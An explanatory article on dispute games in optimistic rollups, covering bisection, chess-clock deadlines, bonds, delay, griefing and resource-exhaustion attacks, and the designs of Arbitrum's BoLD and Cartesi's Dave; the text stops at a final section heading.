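# Delay, griefing and resource-exhaustion attacks on dispute games

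## What a dispute game is and how it can be attacked

A dispute game is a procedure that lets a referee settle a disagreement about the result of a computation too long for the referee to run. Each player posts a claim about what the computation produced. If claims conflict, the referee makes the players narrow their disagreement to a single step, checks that step, and rejects the claim of whoever got it wrong.

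*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) proposed such a game for cloud computing. A client with a weak machine gives the same job to several servers and wants the right answer even if all but one of them lie. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), reports a prototype that handled ordinary Windows programs on live cloud servers. Its number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length.

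The best-known dispute games today run on blockchains. An optimistic rollup executes transactions outside Ethereum, to reduce the load on Ethereum, and reports the results back to it. Ethereum is the "base layer", and the referee is a smart contract on it, a program that the blockchain's nodes execute exactly as written. The contract cannot redo everything the rollup did, so it accepts a reported result if nobody disputes it for about a week and runs a dispute game if somebody does. Rollup developers usually call these games "fraud proofs". The accepted result determines who may withdraw money from the rollup, so getting a false result accepted can be worth a lot of money.

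### Narrowing the disagreement to one step

Before play starts, the players must agree on a starting state S₀, which is the complete contents of the machine at the outset, and a step function F that turns each state into the next, so that Sᵢ = F(Sᵢ₋₁). The function must be deterministic, meaning that a given input state produces the same output state on every machine. Otherwise two honest players could reach different results, and a disagreement would prove nothing. States can be very large, so the players post hashes of them, which are short fingerprints designed so that nobody can feasibly find two states with the same hash.

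Suppose a defender and an adversary disagree about the result of a computation of 1,024 steps. The defender is the honest side, which counts as one player here however many people are in it. The defender has run the computation and claims the correct hash for state 1,024, and the adversary posts a different hash. Both accept state 0, so their versions must diverge somewhere in between. Suppose the adversary's version is correct up to state 699 and false from state 700 on. The two sides first compare hashes for the midpoint, state 512. These match, so the dispute moves to the upper half. Their hashes for state 768 differ, which narrows the dispute to the steps between 512 and 768. The next midpoints are 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699. After ten halvings, only one step is left in dispute, because both sides accept state 699 and disagree about state 700.

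This repeated halving is called bisection. The referee then checks the last step using evidence called the one-step proof. The contract holds only hashes, so in the simplest designs a player supplies the parts of state 699 that the step uses, and the contract checks them against the agreed hash before executing the step.

An adversary can influence which step the dispute ends on, but it cannot avoid the dispute. If it had given the correct hash for state 768, play would have continued between states 768 and 1,024, because the two sides would still have disagreed about the final state. At every stage, they agree on the state at the start of the remaining range and disagree on the state at its end. The range eventually narrows to a single step whose output the adversary has misstated, so a defender who answers every question correctly and on time cannot lose.

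The number of moves depends on how the protocol divides the disputed computation. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) introduced the current dispute protocol of Arbitrum, one of the large rollups. The paper first describes an older version in which one player posts the midpoint and the opponent picks the half to attack. The 1,024-step example would then take twenty moves plus the one-step proof. Arbitrum sped this up by having players cut the disputed stretch into k pieces instead of two. With k = 32, two rounds would be enough for 1,024 steps.

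Doubling the length of the computation adds only one halving, which is why the method works for computations of realistic size. Arbitrum's documentation allows for disputes over as many as 2⁶⁹ steps, which take 69 halvings. The number of moves also depends on what the designer counts as a step. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) considers a dispute about whether a transaction request belongs to a batch of 4,096. Bisecting the machine's execution of that check takes 21 moves per player, while a purpose-built game that follows the tree of hashes over the batch takes four.

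### Deadlines, clocks and censorship

Every move is a transaction on the base layer. Without deadlines, a player who is about to lose could hold the game open forever by not moving, so a player who misses a deadline loses. An adversary may therefore be able to win by blocking the defender's moves until the deadline passes. Whoever assembles the base layer's blocks chooses which transactions go in, and an adversary with enough influence over that choice can keep the defender's moves out while its own go through.

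Giving every move a deadline long enough to outlast such censorship would make the game very slow. With a week per move, the adversary in the 1,024-step example, which has at least ten moves to make, could delay its defeat by ten weeks. Arbitrum's original protocol introduced a chess clock to avoid this. Each player gets one time budget for the whole game, which runs down only while that player has a move to make and stops once the move is on the base layer. A player whose clock reaches zero loses.

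How much time the clock should hold depends on how long the adversary can censor. Nobody can measure this in advance, so designers assume a limit, called the censorship budget, on the total time the adversary can keep honest moves off the base layer. Within this budget, the model that Alvarez and colleagues use lets the adversary start and stop censoring whenever it likes and hold back any or all of the defender's moves. The adversary may also put its own transactions ahead of the defender's, even when it is not censoring. The model does assume that the base layer eventually processes every transaction correctly. For Ethereum the usual budget is about a week, because the community is expected to respond to longer censorship by changing the chain itself (*Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, 2025).

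The other quantity is the nominal delay, the time an honest player needs to make all its moves in one game when nobody censors. It covers computing the answers and getting the transactions into blocks, and it normally comes to a few hours. The allowance on each clock, called the challenge period, then has to satisfy

challenge period ≥ censorship budget + nominal delay.

Suppose the budget is seven days and the nominal delay two hours, the figures in a worked example in *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*. If the clock held exactly seven days, an adversary could censor for all seven and the defender would lose for want of two hours, despite having the correct claim. With seven days and two hours on the clock, the defender finishes just in time. (Authors often say "a week" for both the budget and the challenge period, because the nominal delay is so small beside them.)

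A game between two players can take two challenge periods. The adversary uses all the time on its own clock, while censorship and the ordinary time for moves use up the defender's. At one week per player, this gives the two-week figure in rollup discussions.

In a critique of designs that refute a false claim with a single proof, Teixeira and a co-author argue that the long wait is needed because of possible censorship rather than the back-and-forth of bisection. If an adversary can block one decisive transaction for a week, a window of a few hours is unsafe even when the defender needs only that transaction. The censorship budget is an assumption that nothing inside the game enforces, and if real censorship outlasts it, a correct claim can lose.

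### What a defender spends

Censorship aside, the defender's guarantee holds only while the defender can keep making moves, which cost money. Alvarez and colleagues list three resources, as does *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024), which presents a competing protocol from the rollup project Cartesi.

- **Bonds.** A bond is a deposit that a player locks in the contract along with a claim (in some designs, along with every move) and forfeits on losing. It exists mainly because of Sybils, the many identities or false claims that a single adversary can create. Names are free on a blockchain, so without bonds an adversary could post a million false claims for little more than transaction fees. The protocol's designers set the size of the bond.
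- **Gas.** This is the fee that the base layer charges for executing each transaction. Its price moves with demand, and Arbitrum's documentation allows for an adversary that waits for a period of high fees before attacking.
- **Computation.** To know the correct hash at a midpoint, the defender has to run the computation at least that far, and it may have to do so under time pressure.

These costs fall more heavily on the defender. A developer on Cartesi's dispute protocol notes in *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* that the adversary needs no extra computers to create false claims, because it can make up the states. The defender has to do real work to answer. The adversary can also save on gas by writing a contract that submits many claims and bisections at once.

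Most designs are meant to reimburse the defender in full, but only after it has won. The contract returns its bond, and the losers' forfeited bonds or an outside fund pay for its gas. For Arbitrum One, the main Arbitrum chain, the Arbitrum Foundation is to refund the gas through a separate procedure.

Suppose it costs the defender 1 ETH (Ethereum's currency) to defeat one false claim, and each false claim carries a bond of 5 ETH. The adversary posts twenty false claims in a design where the defender has to answer them all. If the adversary loses, it forfeits 100 ETH, five times the 20 ETH the defender has to spend. But if the defender has only 12 ETH left after posting its own bond, it can defeat only twelve of the claims. Its time runs out with eight unanswered, so it loses the dispute and gets no refund. Shoup's *Fraud Proof Protocols* makes this exception explicit, guaranteeing that the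 defender wins and recovers its costs unless the adversary can exhaust the defender's resources first.

A defender that is sure to get a refund can, to some extent, borrow against it. Arbitrum's documentation relies on contracts that let strangers pool money behind a correct claim without trusting one another, and Alvarez and colleagues treat such pooling as something a good protocol should allow. Pooling helps, but people must still check the claim for themselves and commit money before the clocks run out. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* notes that attackers can pool their money through smart contracts too.

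### Four things an attacker may want

An adversary with a false claim cannot win the argument, but it may have other aims. I

t may simply want delay. While a dispute is open, the rollup cannot confirm the disputed result, and everyone whose withdrawal depends on it has to wait. Arbitrum's documentation stresses that a dispute holds up all pending withdrawals and not only the one somebody objects to. In October 2024 the Arbitrum One bridge, the contract that holds users' deposits on Ethereum, contained about $3.4 billion. At a return of 5% a year, one extra week costs the owners about $3.27 million if all of them are trying to leave at once. That is a deliberately extreme case, and on an ordinary day far less money is waiting. An adversary that only wants delay expects to lose its bonds and asks how much time they buy. With many participants and many Sybils, the answer depends heavily on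 the order in which the protocol schedules the fights.

Griefing means accepting a loss to impose costs on someone else. The usual measure is the resource ratio, which is the adversary's spending divided by the spending it forces on the defender (Shoup calls it the griefing ratio). At a ratio of 10, the adversary spends ten dollars for every dollar the defender has to spend, and at a ratio below 1, the attack is cheaper than the defence. Refunds reduce the harm from griefing but don't eliminate it, since the defender's money is still tied up during the dispute, and users who waited for a withdrawal get nothing from a refund of the defender's gas. A delay attack is often a form of griefing against users.

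In an exhaustion attack, the adversary tries to stop the defender from continuing by making so many claims and moves that the defender runs short of machines or of money for bonds or gas. Alvarez and colleagues observe that a delay attack can become an exhaustion attack if it keeps the game going for a very large number of moves. Driving out one defender may not settle the dispute, because in some designs another honest participant can take over the claim.

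If nobody takes over from a defender who has run out of money, the adversary can get the most valuable outcome, a false result. Challenges to the correct claim go unanswered, its time runs out, and the contract accepts a false claim instead. The contract only checks the steps that players submit and keeps time, so it cannot distinguish this defender from a liar who has given up.

### The imbalance in what the two sides can win

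In a rollup, a false result can let the adversary withdraw other people's money, potentially everything the system holds. The defender gets none of that money by winning. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* concludes that, at the limit, one should expect the adversary to spend resources approaching the total value locked in the rollup, and not count on the defender to match them.

The numbers for Arbitrum One show the size of the gap. On one side is the bridge's $3.4 billion. On the other are the defender's returned bonds, its refunded gas and a proposed bounty of 1% of the funds confiscated from the adversary, which defenders share in proportion to the challenge bonds they put up. If an adversary had to burn $1 billion on an attack whether or not it succeeded, and success brought in the full $3.4 billion, it would break even at a chance of success of about 30%. (This ignores the possibility that the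 stolen assets would lose much of their value, or that people would intervene to recover them.)

Arbitrum's documentation responds that the honest side represents everyone with funds on the chain, who have a lot to gain from a successful defence because it saves their own assets. Together they do have as much at stake as the attacker, but each has a reason to leave the work and the risk to the others. The same documentation acknowledges this free-riding problem among the validators who are supposed to check claims, and suggests future rewards for checking. The money for a defence therefore probably exists, but it may not arrive in time.

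The imbalance is much milder for an attacker that seeks only delay. A commenter on Shoup's article points out that such an attacker's direct profit is limited, and doubts that designers should size every bond for the worst conceivable case. The attacker might still gain indirectly, but it has no $3.4 billion prize to offset its lost bonds.

### What "one honest participant suffices" assumes

Under the logic of a dispute game, one honest participant is enough to secure the result, as descriptions of these games often say. The referee checks a disputed step instead of counting votes, so a thousand dishonest participants cannot defeat one correct claim. But reaching that step a thousand times costs money, and this guarantee does not determine who pays.

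More careful versions of the single-challenger assumption also require honest parties to have enough resources. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups* refers to a single honest agent "with enough tokens to participate", and Arbitrum's documentation makes its guarantee depend on honest parties being able to pay the costs of the game. In *Fraud proofs war*, a talk at the Ethereum conference Devcon, Donno (2024) describes the original assumption as too simple because an attacker can try to outlast the defenders economically.

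Nehab and colleagues define "one honest player" as a unit of resources rather than a person. Ten honest people with a laptop and no savings may amount to less than one unit, and one rich person may amount to several. The assumption that an honest player exists then means that somebody is willing and able to commit at least one unit to the correct claim.

Protocols that need only "one honest participant" can differ in how much money that participant needs and in whether the amount grows with the adversary's spending. If a protocol guarantees a resource ratio of just 10, only a defender with about $100 million available can stop an adversary willing to spend $1 billion. If the defender's costs grow with the logarithm of the adversary's spending, a person of ordinary means might be able to defend the protocol.

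## Delay attacks when challenges are fought one at a time

A dispute between two players ends within about two weeks. With many claimants, the length of the dispute depends on how the contract arranges their matches, and some arrangements let an adversary cause as much delay as it can pay for. In December 2022, Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum, publicly acknowledged that the protocol had this weakness. Ed Felten, a co-founder, explained the problem in the company's *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups* and remarked that protocol designers often don't like to discuss it.

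### Two ways to handle many claimants

The difficulty predates rollups. Canetti and colleagues suggested two ways to extend their cloud-computing game to more than two servers, and *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) works out what each would require on a blockchain.

One way to settle a dispute among many players is to eliminate liars in successive rounds. The referee collects a final hash from every player and, if the hashes differ, leads all the players through a joint bisection. This finds a step where all remaining players agree on the state before it but at least two disagree on the state after it. Each player then supplies evidence for its own version of that step, and the referee removes everyone whose evidence fails. The rounds continue until all remaining players have the same final hash. Each round removes at least one player, so p players need at most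 p rounds.

An adversary can get close to that maximum by staggering its errors. Take the 1,024-step computation again, with one defender and 100 Sybils. If one Sybil departs from the true computation at step 1, another at step 2 and so on, each round exposes only the Sybil with the earliest error. The game then lasts 100 rounds, and the defender has to get through up to 1,000 halvings and 100 one-step proofs. If the adversary can also stall every round for a week, the whole thing takes nearly two years. (Had all the Sybils made the same error at the same step, one round would have been enough.)

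The alternative is to let every pair of players who disagree fight a separate match at the same time. Extra Sybils then don't prolong the game, but the defender must play 100 matches at once, and each may lead to a different part of the computation. Nehab and Teixeira reject this because the players' computers soon can't keep up.

Either way, the defender's burden therefore grows in proportion to the number of Sybils. That is tolerable in cloud computing, where the client decides how many servers to hire, but in a permissionless system, which anybody can join, the adversary decides how many Sybils there are. In the forum thread under *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups*, a Cartesi contributor points out that an adversary with x funds could use Canetti's protocol to make honest parties spend x too and delay the result for a time proportional to x.

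### Losing on purpose

Letting one player represent everyone who posted the same claim would save work, but it is unsafe when a claim consists only of the final state.

Suppose an adversary controls two players. One posts the true hash for state 1,024 and the other posts a false one. In their match, the player with the true claim deliberately gives a wrong hash for state 512. Its partner disputes that hash, and the bisection continues in the lower half until it reaches a step that the first player cannot prove, so the first player loses. It could also lose by letting its clock run out, which takes longer. If the contract treated this loss as a defeat for everyone backing the true hash, it would throw out the true result.

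*Fraud Proofs Are Broken* describes the weakness of this kind of game as revealing liars rather than lies. The loser has made a false statement at some point, but its original claim may still be correct, so the contract can safely remove only the player. Players must therefore sign every move they make, and nobody can move on another player's behalf. Honest parties also cannot reliably recognise one another. As Alvarez and colleagues note, each must post its own bond on the true claim, even if a hundred others already have.

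A simple knockout tournament fails because of the same weakness. It works well if all the final hashes are different, because the honest player wins every match and needs only about log₂ p of them. But if several players share a final hash, two of them will eventually meet, and the referee has no grounds for eliminating either. Nehab and Teixeira considered merging such players into teams, but teammates may disagree about the intermediate states, which leads to further disputes within the team. In the worst case, colluding players can force an honest one to prove every step, and the referee saves no work compared with running the computation itself.

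On paper, a dispute game can keep delay from growing in proportion to the number of Sybils, even if they lose deliberately. In the same forum thread, a member of the Kleros Cooperative, which builds blockchain applications, describes draft notes for a game that pits many players against one. If the many give different answers during the game, a matching procedure sorts them into smaller games. An attacker with x resources can then delay the result for a number of periods on the order of (log x)³. That grows much more slowly than x, but the advantage appears only when x is large. Ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms, the delay is roughly 1,000 periods for x = 1,000, which is no better than delay proportional to x, and about 8,000 for x = 1,000,000. Kleros had no implementation to test.

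### Arbitrum's protocols before BoLD

Arbitrum's original design appeared in an academic paper in 2018. One player posted a claim, and anybody else with a bond could challenge it during a set window. The claimant then had to beat every challenger, one after another. If the claimant lost a single match, the claim was rejected and the rollup returned to its previous state. Each challenger needed a separate match because otherwise an adversary could have posted a false claim and had it accepted by sending a confederate to challenge it and lose on purpose.

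These rules prevented the rollup from accepting false results, but they didn't ensure that it would ever accept a true one. An adversary could post a false claim, lose its bond, and post another false claim as soon as the rollup had returned to its previous state. If the adversary always got its transactions in first, as Offchain Labs assumes, an honest claimant might never get to post a claim. The delay had no upper limit, and each further round cost the adversary one bond.

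The version Arbitrum deployed in 2020 lets rival claims coexist as branches. After someone posts a claim about the next state, others have one challenge period to post rivals. Other players can also put a bond behind a claim within one challenge period of its posting. Two players with bonds on rival claims can fight a match, and the loser forfeits its bond and leaves the game. After the deadline for bonds, the contract removes any claim that no remaining player backs, along with everything built on it. A claim becomes final when it is more than one challenge period old and has no surviving rivals.

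This does guarantee progress. The deadlines stop the adversary from endlessly bringing in new players, and an honest player never loses a match, so the honest side eventually outlasts everyone else. How soon this happens depends on how many matches can run at the same time.

Alvarez and colleagues use the term "full concurrency" for a version with no limit on simultaneous matches. If M honest players face N corrupt ones on false claims, the honest side plays M × N matches, so five honest players and ten corrupt ones would play fifty. The matches all run in parallel, so the dispute still ends after about two challenge periods. The adversary gains nothing by having confederates lose on purpose, because an honest player can challenge a false claimant without waiting for other matches to finish.

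Full concurrency makes it hard to decide how large the bond should be. The adversary's ten forfeited bonds have to pay for fifty matches, so each must cover the honest side's gas in five. With fifty honest players, each bond would have to cover fifty matches, and the designers can't know in advance how many honest players will take part. They could instead require a separate deposit for each match and use the loser's deposit to pay the winner's gas. But each of the five honest players would then need ten more deposits at once, which would make it easier for the adversary to exhaust their funds.

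Arbitrum chose partial concurrency instead. A player can fight only one match at a time, but different pairs can play simultaneously. Every match removes one corrupt player, so N matches are enough (ten instead of fifty in the example). This limits gas costs, but it lets the adversary decide who has to wait.

### How ten bonds buy twenty weeks

Suppose the adversary controls ten players and the challenge period is one week. The attack Alvarez and colleagues describe then works as follows.

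1. Before the deadline, one of the ten players puts its bond on a false claim. The other nine put theirs on the true claim, alongside the honest players.
2. The honest players try to challenge the false claimant, and so does one of the nine confederates. The adversary gets its own transaction in first, so the false claimant is now busy. The honest players have nobody else to fight, because everyone else has a bond on the same claim as they do.
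3. The false claimant uses up almost all the time on its clock, and the confederate lets its own clock run out. After about two weeks, the confederate loses its bond and leaves the game.
4. The next confederate gets in ahead of the honest players and does the same. By the time all nine have lost, eighteen weeks have passed.
5. An honest player finally gets its match. The false claimant spends a week running down its clock, and censorship of the honest player's moves can take up another week. The false claimant then loses, and the true claim has no rival left.

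The whole attack takes about twenty weeks and costs ten bonds. In general, N bonds buy

2(N − 1) + 2 = 2N challenge periods.

Offchain Labs gives a more cautious estimate of about N periods, though it allows that each confederate may use up one or two. At N periods, ten bonds would cause ten weeks of delay instead of twenty. By either estimate, an adversary pays twice as much for twice the delay.

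Very little of this delay depends on censorship. Without any censorship, the attack would still take about nineteen weeks. In the first nine matches the adversary controls both clocks and can let them run, so it can save its entire censorship budget for the last match.

The adversary must win the race to face the false claimant nine times in a row. If an honest player gets in first even once, the false claimant loses that match and the remaining confederates have no opponent. Those confederates get their bonds back because they staked them on the winning claim. The 2N figure is therefore a worst case that rests on a strong assumption about transaction ordering. However, the adversary also chooses when each of the nine matches ends, which should make the next race easier to win.

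The confederates need to put their bonds on the true claim because honest players can't challenge them there. If they bonded on false claims, honest players could challenge any who were waiting for a match, and several honest players could remove several of them at once.

For the same reason, more honest players don't help. A hundred would wait as long as one, and each would have a bond locked up for twenty weeks. Their gas costs stay small, since the honest side fights only one match in the whole dispute. Most of the harm falls on users waiting to withdraw. Arbitrum's documentation gives an extreme rate of $3.27 million a week, at which a twenty-week delay would cost users about $65 million. For the adversary to lose as much, each of its ten bonds would have to be about $6.5 million.

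### Why larger bonds were not enough

Raising the bond makes each week of delay more expensive, but it also keeps people out. A contributor to the Ethereum research thread *Delay Attacks on Rollups* writes that with no bond, anyone could take part and delay the result forever, while a very high bond would make delay expensive but leave few people able to defend a claim. Nehab and Teixeira add that a fixed bond can always turn out too small, because the value at stake may grow until endless delay is worth paying for. If the bond grows with the value at stake, only the wealthy can join a dispute over a large rollup.

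The adversary pays the full N bonds for 2N periods of delay only if none of the forfeited money returns to it. Nehab and Teixeira discuss a proposal that gives the winner of a match half of the loser's bond and burns the other half. Burning matters because the adversary is on both sides of the first nine matches in this attack. If each winner immediately received the loser's whole bond, the false claimant would collect nine bonds from its confederates, and twenty weeks of delay would cost the adversary just one bond. With half of each bond burned, the same delay costs five and a half bonds.

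Arbitrum also had a rule that raised the required bond exponentially with the time since the first unresolved claim had passed its deadline. A commenter under *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups* objected that this would force honest parties to keep more money available. Arbitrum's side replied that honest parties tend to post their bonds early, so the increase should mostly affect attackers. That may be true of attackers who post late, but in the twenty-week attack all ten bonds are posted before the deadline, at the ordinary price. The rule would do little about that attack, though it would make it more expensive to start another while the first was still going on.

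### A list of permitted validators

Offchain Labs allowed only approved validators to take part in disputes on Arbitrum until it had a better protocol. In its post, the company called this restriction temporary and gave the delay attack as the reason. Felten and Jordan (2023), in *BOLD, Permissionless Validation for Arbitrum Chains*, gave the same reason the following August for Arbitrum One and a second chain, Nova. They warned that a malicious validator could hold up withdrawals for as long as it was willing to keep spending money. According to Alvarez and colleagues, the list of approved validators had more than ten members by April 2024, all with well-known reputations.

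A list like this limits N but does not solve the scheduling problem. Eleven members of a twelve-member list could still conspire to delay a result by up to 22 weeks. The list offers protection because an adversary would have to recruit established organisations instead of inventing names, and each organisation would have to lose a match in public, on a permanent record.

Restricting challenges to a list of participants makes the security guarantee much narrower. The rollup needs one honest member of the list who is online and willing to act, instead of one honest participant anywhere. An outsider who knows from running the computation that a claim is false can't challenge it, even if they can afford the bond. If every member is corrupt or fails to respond, the contract accepts the false claim once the time to challenge it runs out. Nehab and Teixeira object that such a list gives its members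 undue authority over everybody else.

*Fraud Proofs Are Broken* is less critical, and calls disputes among approved validators much better than no disputes and acceptable as an intermediate stage. But a rollup can't safely open disputes to everyone while the underlying game is still vulnerable to Sybil attacks. Arbitrum and Cartesi both later designed games in which players commit to every intermediate state at the start, so a player with the true claim can no longer lose by lying about a midpoint.

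## Committing to every step so that defenders can share one claim

In 2022, Nehab and Teixeira introduced the commitment to every intermediate state to stop players from defending a true claim and deliberately losing. Offchain Labs first publicly described BoLD, which uses the same idea, in August 2023. Alvarez and colleagues write that they designed BoLD independently.

### A commitment to eight steps

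The commitment is the root of a Merkle tree, which condenses a long list into one hash and lets anyone prove later which item is at a given position. For a computation of eight steps, the list is h₁ to h₈, the hashes of the states after each step. The tree can omit state 0 because everyone already agrees on it. The player hashes h₁ with h₂ to get h₁₋₂, and does the same with the other pairs to get h₃₋₄, h₅₋₆ and h₇₋₈. Hashing these in pairs gives h₁₋₄ and h₅₋₈, and hashing those two together gives the root, h₁₋₈. The player posts this root as its claim. The root is called a history commitment, or a "computation hash" in Cartesi's papers.

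The rollup still needs to know the final state, so the player supplies h₈ along with h₇, h₅₋₆ and h₁₋₄. The contract hashes h₇ with h₈, combines the result with h₅₋₆, combines that with h₁₋₄, and checks that the final hash matches the posted root. This method, called a Merkle proof, takes three extra hashes for a list of eight and only thirty for a list of a billion.

Suppose the defender has posted the true root, while the adversary's version is correct through state 5 and false from state 6 on. The bisection then goes as follows.

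1. Each side reveals the two hashes directly below its root. The contract hashes each pair and rejects it unless it produces the root that side posted. Both sides show the same h₁₋₄ but different hashes for steps 5 to 8, so the dispute moves to the right half of the tree.
2. Each side splits its hash for steps 5 to 8, and the contract makes the same check. The two sides now differ on both halves. The contract is looking for the earliest disagreement, so it continues with steps 5 and 6.
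3. Each side reveals its hashes for states 5 and 6. They agree on state 5 and disagree on state 6.
4. A one-step proof shows which hash for state 6 follows from state 5.

If the histories had first differed at state 5, the last agreed state would have been state 4, in the other half of the tree. A player would then have proved h₄ against its root by supplying h₃, h₁₋₂ and h₅₋₈.

### Why nobody can misplay a true claim

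Now suppose the adversary has a confederate who posts the true root and intends to lose. When the confederate has to split h₅₋₈, it needs two hashes that together produce h₅₋₈, and finding any pair other than the true one is infeasible. The same is true at every level of the tree, so the confederate only ever has one move that the contract will accept. Submitting an invalid one-step proof doesn't help the confederate lose either, because the contract rejects it and keeps waiting for a valid one.

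A player who wants to lie about a midpoint must include the lie in the tree from the start, which produces a different root. The contract treats that root as a separate claim, even if its final state is correct. When that claim loses, the true claim remains in the dispute.

The confederate can still stay silent. If nobody answers for a claim before its time runs out, the claim and everyone who backed it lose. But because only one answer is acceptable, the contract can take it from anyone. An honest stranger who has run the computation sees that the posted root matches their own and makes the next move. If the confederate moves, it has to make the correct move and pay the gas.

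Alvarez and colleagues call this trustless cooperation. Honest players don't need to know who else is honest, because they only have to recognise a correct root. Together they need only one bond on the true claim, and they have to defeat each false claim only once. If five honest players face ten corrupt ones, each backing a different false claim, the honest side needs ten matches and one bond, instead of the fifty matches and five bonds it would need in Arbitrum's fully concurrent game.

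Paying people to help defend a claim is harder. Nehab and colleagues suggest giving anyone who makes a successful move for a claim tokens that entitle them to a share of the losers' bonds if the claim wins. But every honest player would make the same move, so someone could copy a pending transaction and collect the reward. The researchers propose hiding the moves cryptographically until they count, and leave the details to future work.

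### The price of recording every step

A state hash is itself the root of a Merkle tree, built over the machine's memory. When an instruction changes one word of memory, the player has to recompute every hash on the path from that word to the root. With 2³⁰ words of memory, that means about thirty hashes for a single changed word, while the instruction itself may be a simple addition. Running t steps takes effort proportional to t. Nehab and Teixeira put the effort of committing to all of them at

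t × k × log s,

where s is the amount of memory and k reflects the cost of hashing. Storage is a problem too. At 32 bytes per hash, the leaves for a computation of 2⁵⁵ steps would fill more than a billion gigabytes.

Both protocols therefore use sparse commitments, which record the state only once every so many steps. Nehab and Teixeira tested this on a program that calculated electricity bills for 100 households. It ran under Linux and took 10.2 billion instructions, which one processor core executed in 109 seconds. Recording a hash every 2²⁴ steps (about 16.8 million) raised this to 250 seconds, even though the program needed only about 610 hashes. Hashing on eight cores cut the time to 163 seconds.

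*Generalized History Commitment Backend*, an undated working note on BoLD's software, similarly states that computing and collecting 2,048 hashes during the execution of one block takes about five minutes on a modern MacBook Pro.

### Disputes in levels

A sparse commitment leaves gaps, so the players need a second, finer dispute inside the gap where they disagree. Alvarez and colleagues illustrate this with a computation of 2⁵⁵ instructions. The players treat every 2²⁵ instructions (about 34 million) as one coarse step and commit to the state after each of the 2³⁰ coarse steps. Halving the disputed range 30 times leaves one coarse step, where they agree on the starting state but disagree on the ending state. Neither commitment covers the states in between, so each side posts a new commitment to the 2²⁵ states inside that step, and another 25 halvings leave one instruction.

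The total is still 55 halvings, but each side computes 2³⁰ + 2²⁵ hashes instead of 2⁵⁵, about 32 million times fewer. At the pace in the working note, 2³⁰ hashes would still take one laptop about five years. This is a rough estimate, since the time per hash depends on how much the machine does between hashes.

Alvarez and colleagues found that three levels reduced the work to a reasonable amount. Arbitrum's version went live on Ethereum on 12 February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*. A dispute there starts with blocks of transactions. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* describes how it then moves to "big steps" within one block and finally to "small steps", where a one-step proof settles it. Cartesi's prototype used four levels, with hashes every 2²⁴ steps, then every 2¹⁴, every 2⁷ and finally every step. In a knockout tournament, extra levels can add long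 delays.

### Why sub-disputes need their own bonds

Sparse commitments bring back part of the problem that full commitments solved. If the players in the eight-step example record only every fourth state, the true claim commits to h₄ and h₈, and a false claim commits to h₄ and a different hash for state 8. To settle the dispute, the players must fill in states 5 to 8.

A confederate who backs the true coarse claim can now post a fine commitment that ends correctly at h₈ but contains false hashes for states 6 and 7. This commitment will lose when an opponent challenges it on those states. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD* calls such a commitment a "frenemy", because it agrees with the honest one at both ends and differs in the middle. If the contract allowed only one fine commitment for each coarse claim, the confederate could post first and make the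 true claim lose.

The contract therefore has to let honest players post their own fine commitment beside the confederate's. In Nehab and Teixeira's design, a team that agreed on the coarse commitment splits into as many smaller teams as there are different fine commitments. Each fine commitment needs its own bond, because otherwise an adversary could again flood the dispute with false claims, this time one level down. Ordinary bisection moves don't need a bond in either protocol, since the commitment above them already determines what they must contain.

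These bonds also burden the defender. Suppose the adversary posts 100 false coarse claims, each with its first error in a different coarse step. At the top level, one bond on the true claim is enough. But if the defender has to fight all 100 claims at once, the disputes lead to 100 different coarse steps, and the defender must post a separate fine commitment with a separate bond for each. In this way, N false claims at one level can demand N defending bonds at the next. (If all the first errors fell in the same coarse step, one fine commitment would serve against all of them, so an adversary would spread the errors out.)

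Alvarez and colleagues accept that an adversary can force the honest side to spend on bonds and gas in proportion to what the adversary spends, though they say realistic settings can make the adversary spend ten times as much as the honest side. A tournament gives the defender one match at a time, so the defender needs only one bond per level, but the dispute takes longer.

Confirming a top-level claim in BoLD doesn't establish which of the fine commitments were honest, so the contract can't yet return the lower-level bonds. The Arbitrum Foundation describes a procedure where players continue the sub-disputes after confirmation to settle who should get their bonds back. Starting a fresh game at each level would give the adversary a new censorship budget each time, and with L levels the refunds could take 2L challenge periods. Carrying over the time already counted reduces this to L + 1 periods.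 With three levels, that is about four weeks instead of six.

Users don't have to wait for these refunds, because the contract has already confirmed the result. But the defender's money stays locked up, and a defender who stops playing once the true claim has won may lose a bond. The procedure can also return a bond to an adversary in a sub-dispute that no honest player needed to enter. The Foundation tolerates this because the adversary only breaks even, and notes that the rule would have to change if winners of sub-disputes also received a reward.

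### One coarse step with a validity proof

Disputes need several levels because the contract can execute only a very small step. In Dave, Nehab and colleagues avoid the need for several levels by using a validity proof for the last step, which is a short cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly. The contract can check this proof without running the computation.

The designers first make each step large enough that running it takes about as much computation as updating the state hash afterwards. Hashing after every step then roughly doubles the total computation, which is acceptable. The players commit to the state after each step and use bisection to find the first one on which they disagree. One of them then submits a validity proof that its hash for the next state follows from the last agreed state.

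Proving a whole coarse step removes the finer levels. The players never have to fill in the states inside the step, so a confederate cannot post false ones. In the example with 2⁵⁵ steps, a proof covering 2²⁵ instructions would replace the last 25 halvings and all their bonds. Larger coarse steps mean fewer hashes but require more computation to prove, so their size is a compromise.

Validity proofs take a lot of computation to produce. In 2024, Nehab and colleagues wrote that it would take a supercomputer to prove a computation that an ordinary laptop could run comfortably. In Dave, posting a claim requires no proof, and the defender has to produce at most one proof per match, covering a tiny part of the computation. The paper allows about two hours for all the moves in a match, including the time to produce the proof on fairly accessible hardware. Rollups are also increasingly exploring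 disputes that a single proof settles without bisection, according to *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025).

Nehab and colleagues point out that BoLD could use the same kind of coarse step and would then need only one level. The defender would no longer have to post 100 extra bonds against the 100 false claims in the earlier example. But BoLD has the defender fight all false claims at the same time, so the defender might have to produce up to 100 validity proofs at once, which Nehab and colleagues warn would take extraordinary computing power.

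## BoLD: settling all conflicting claims at once

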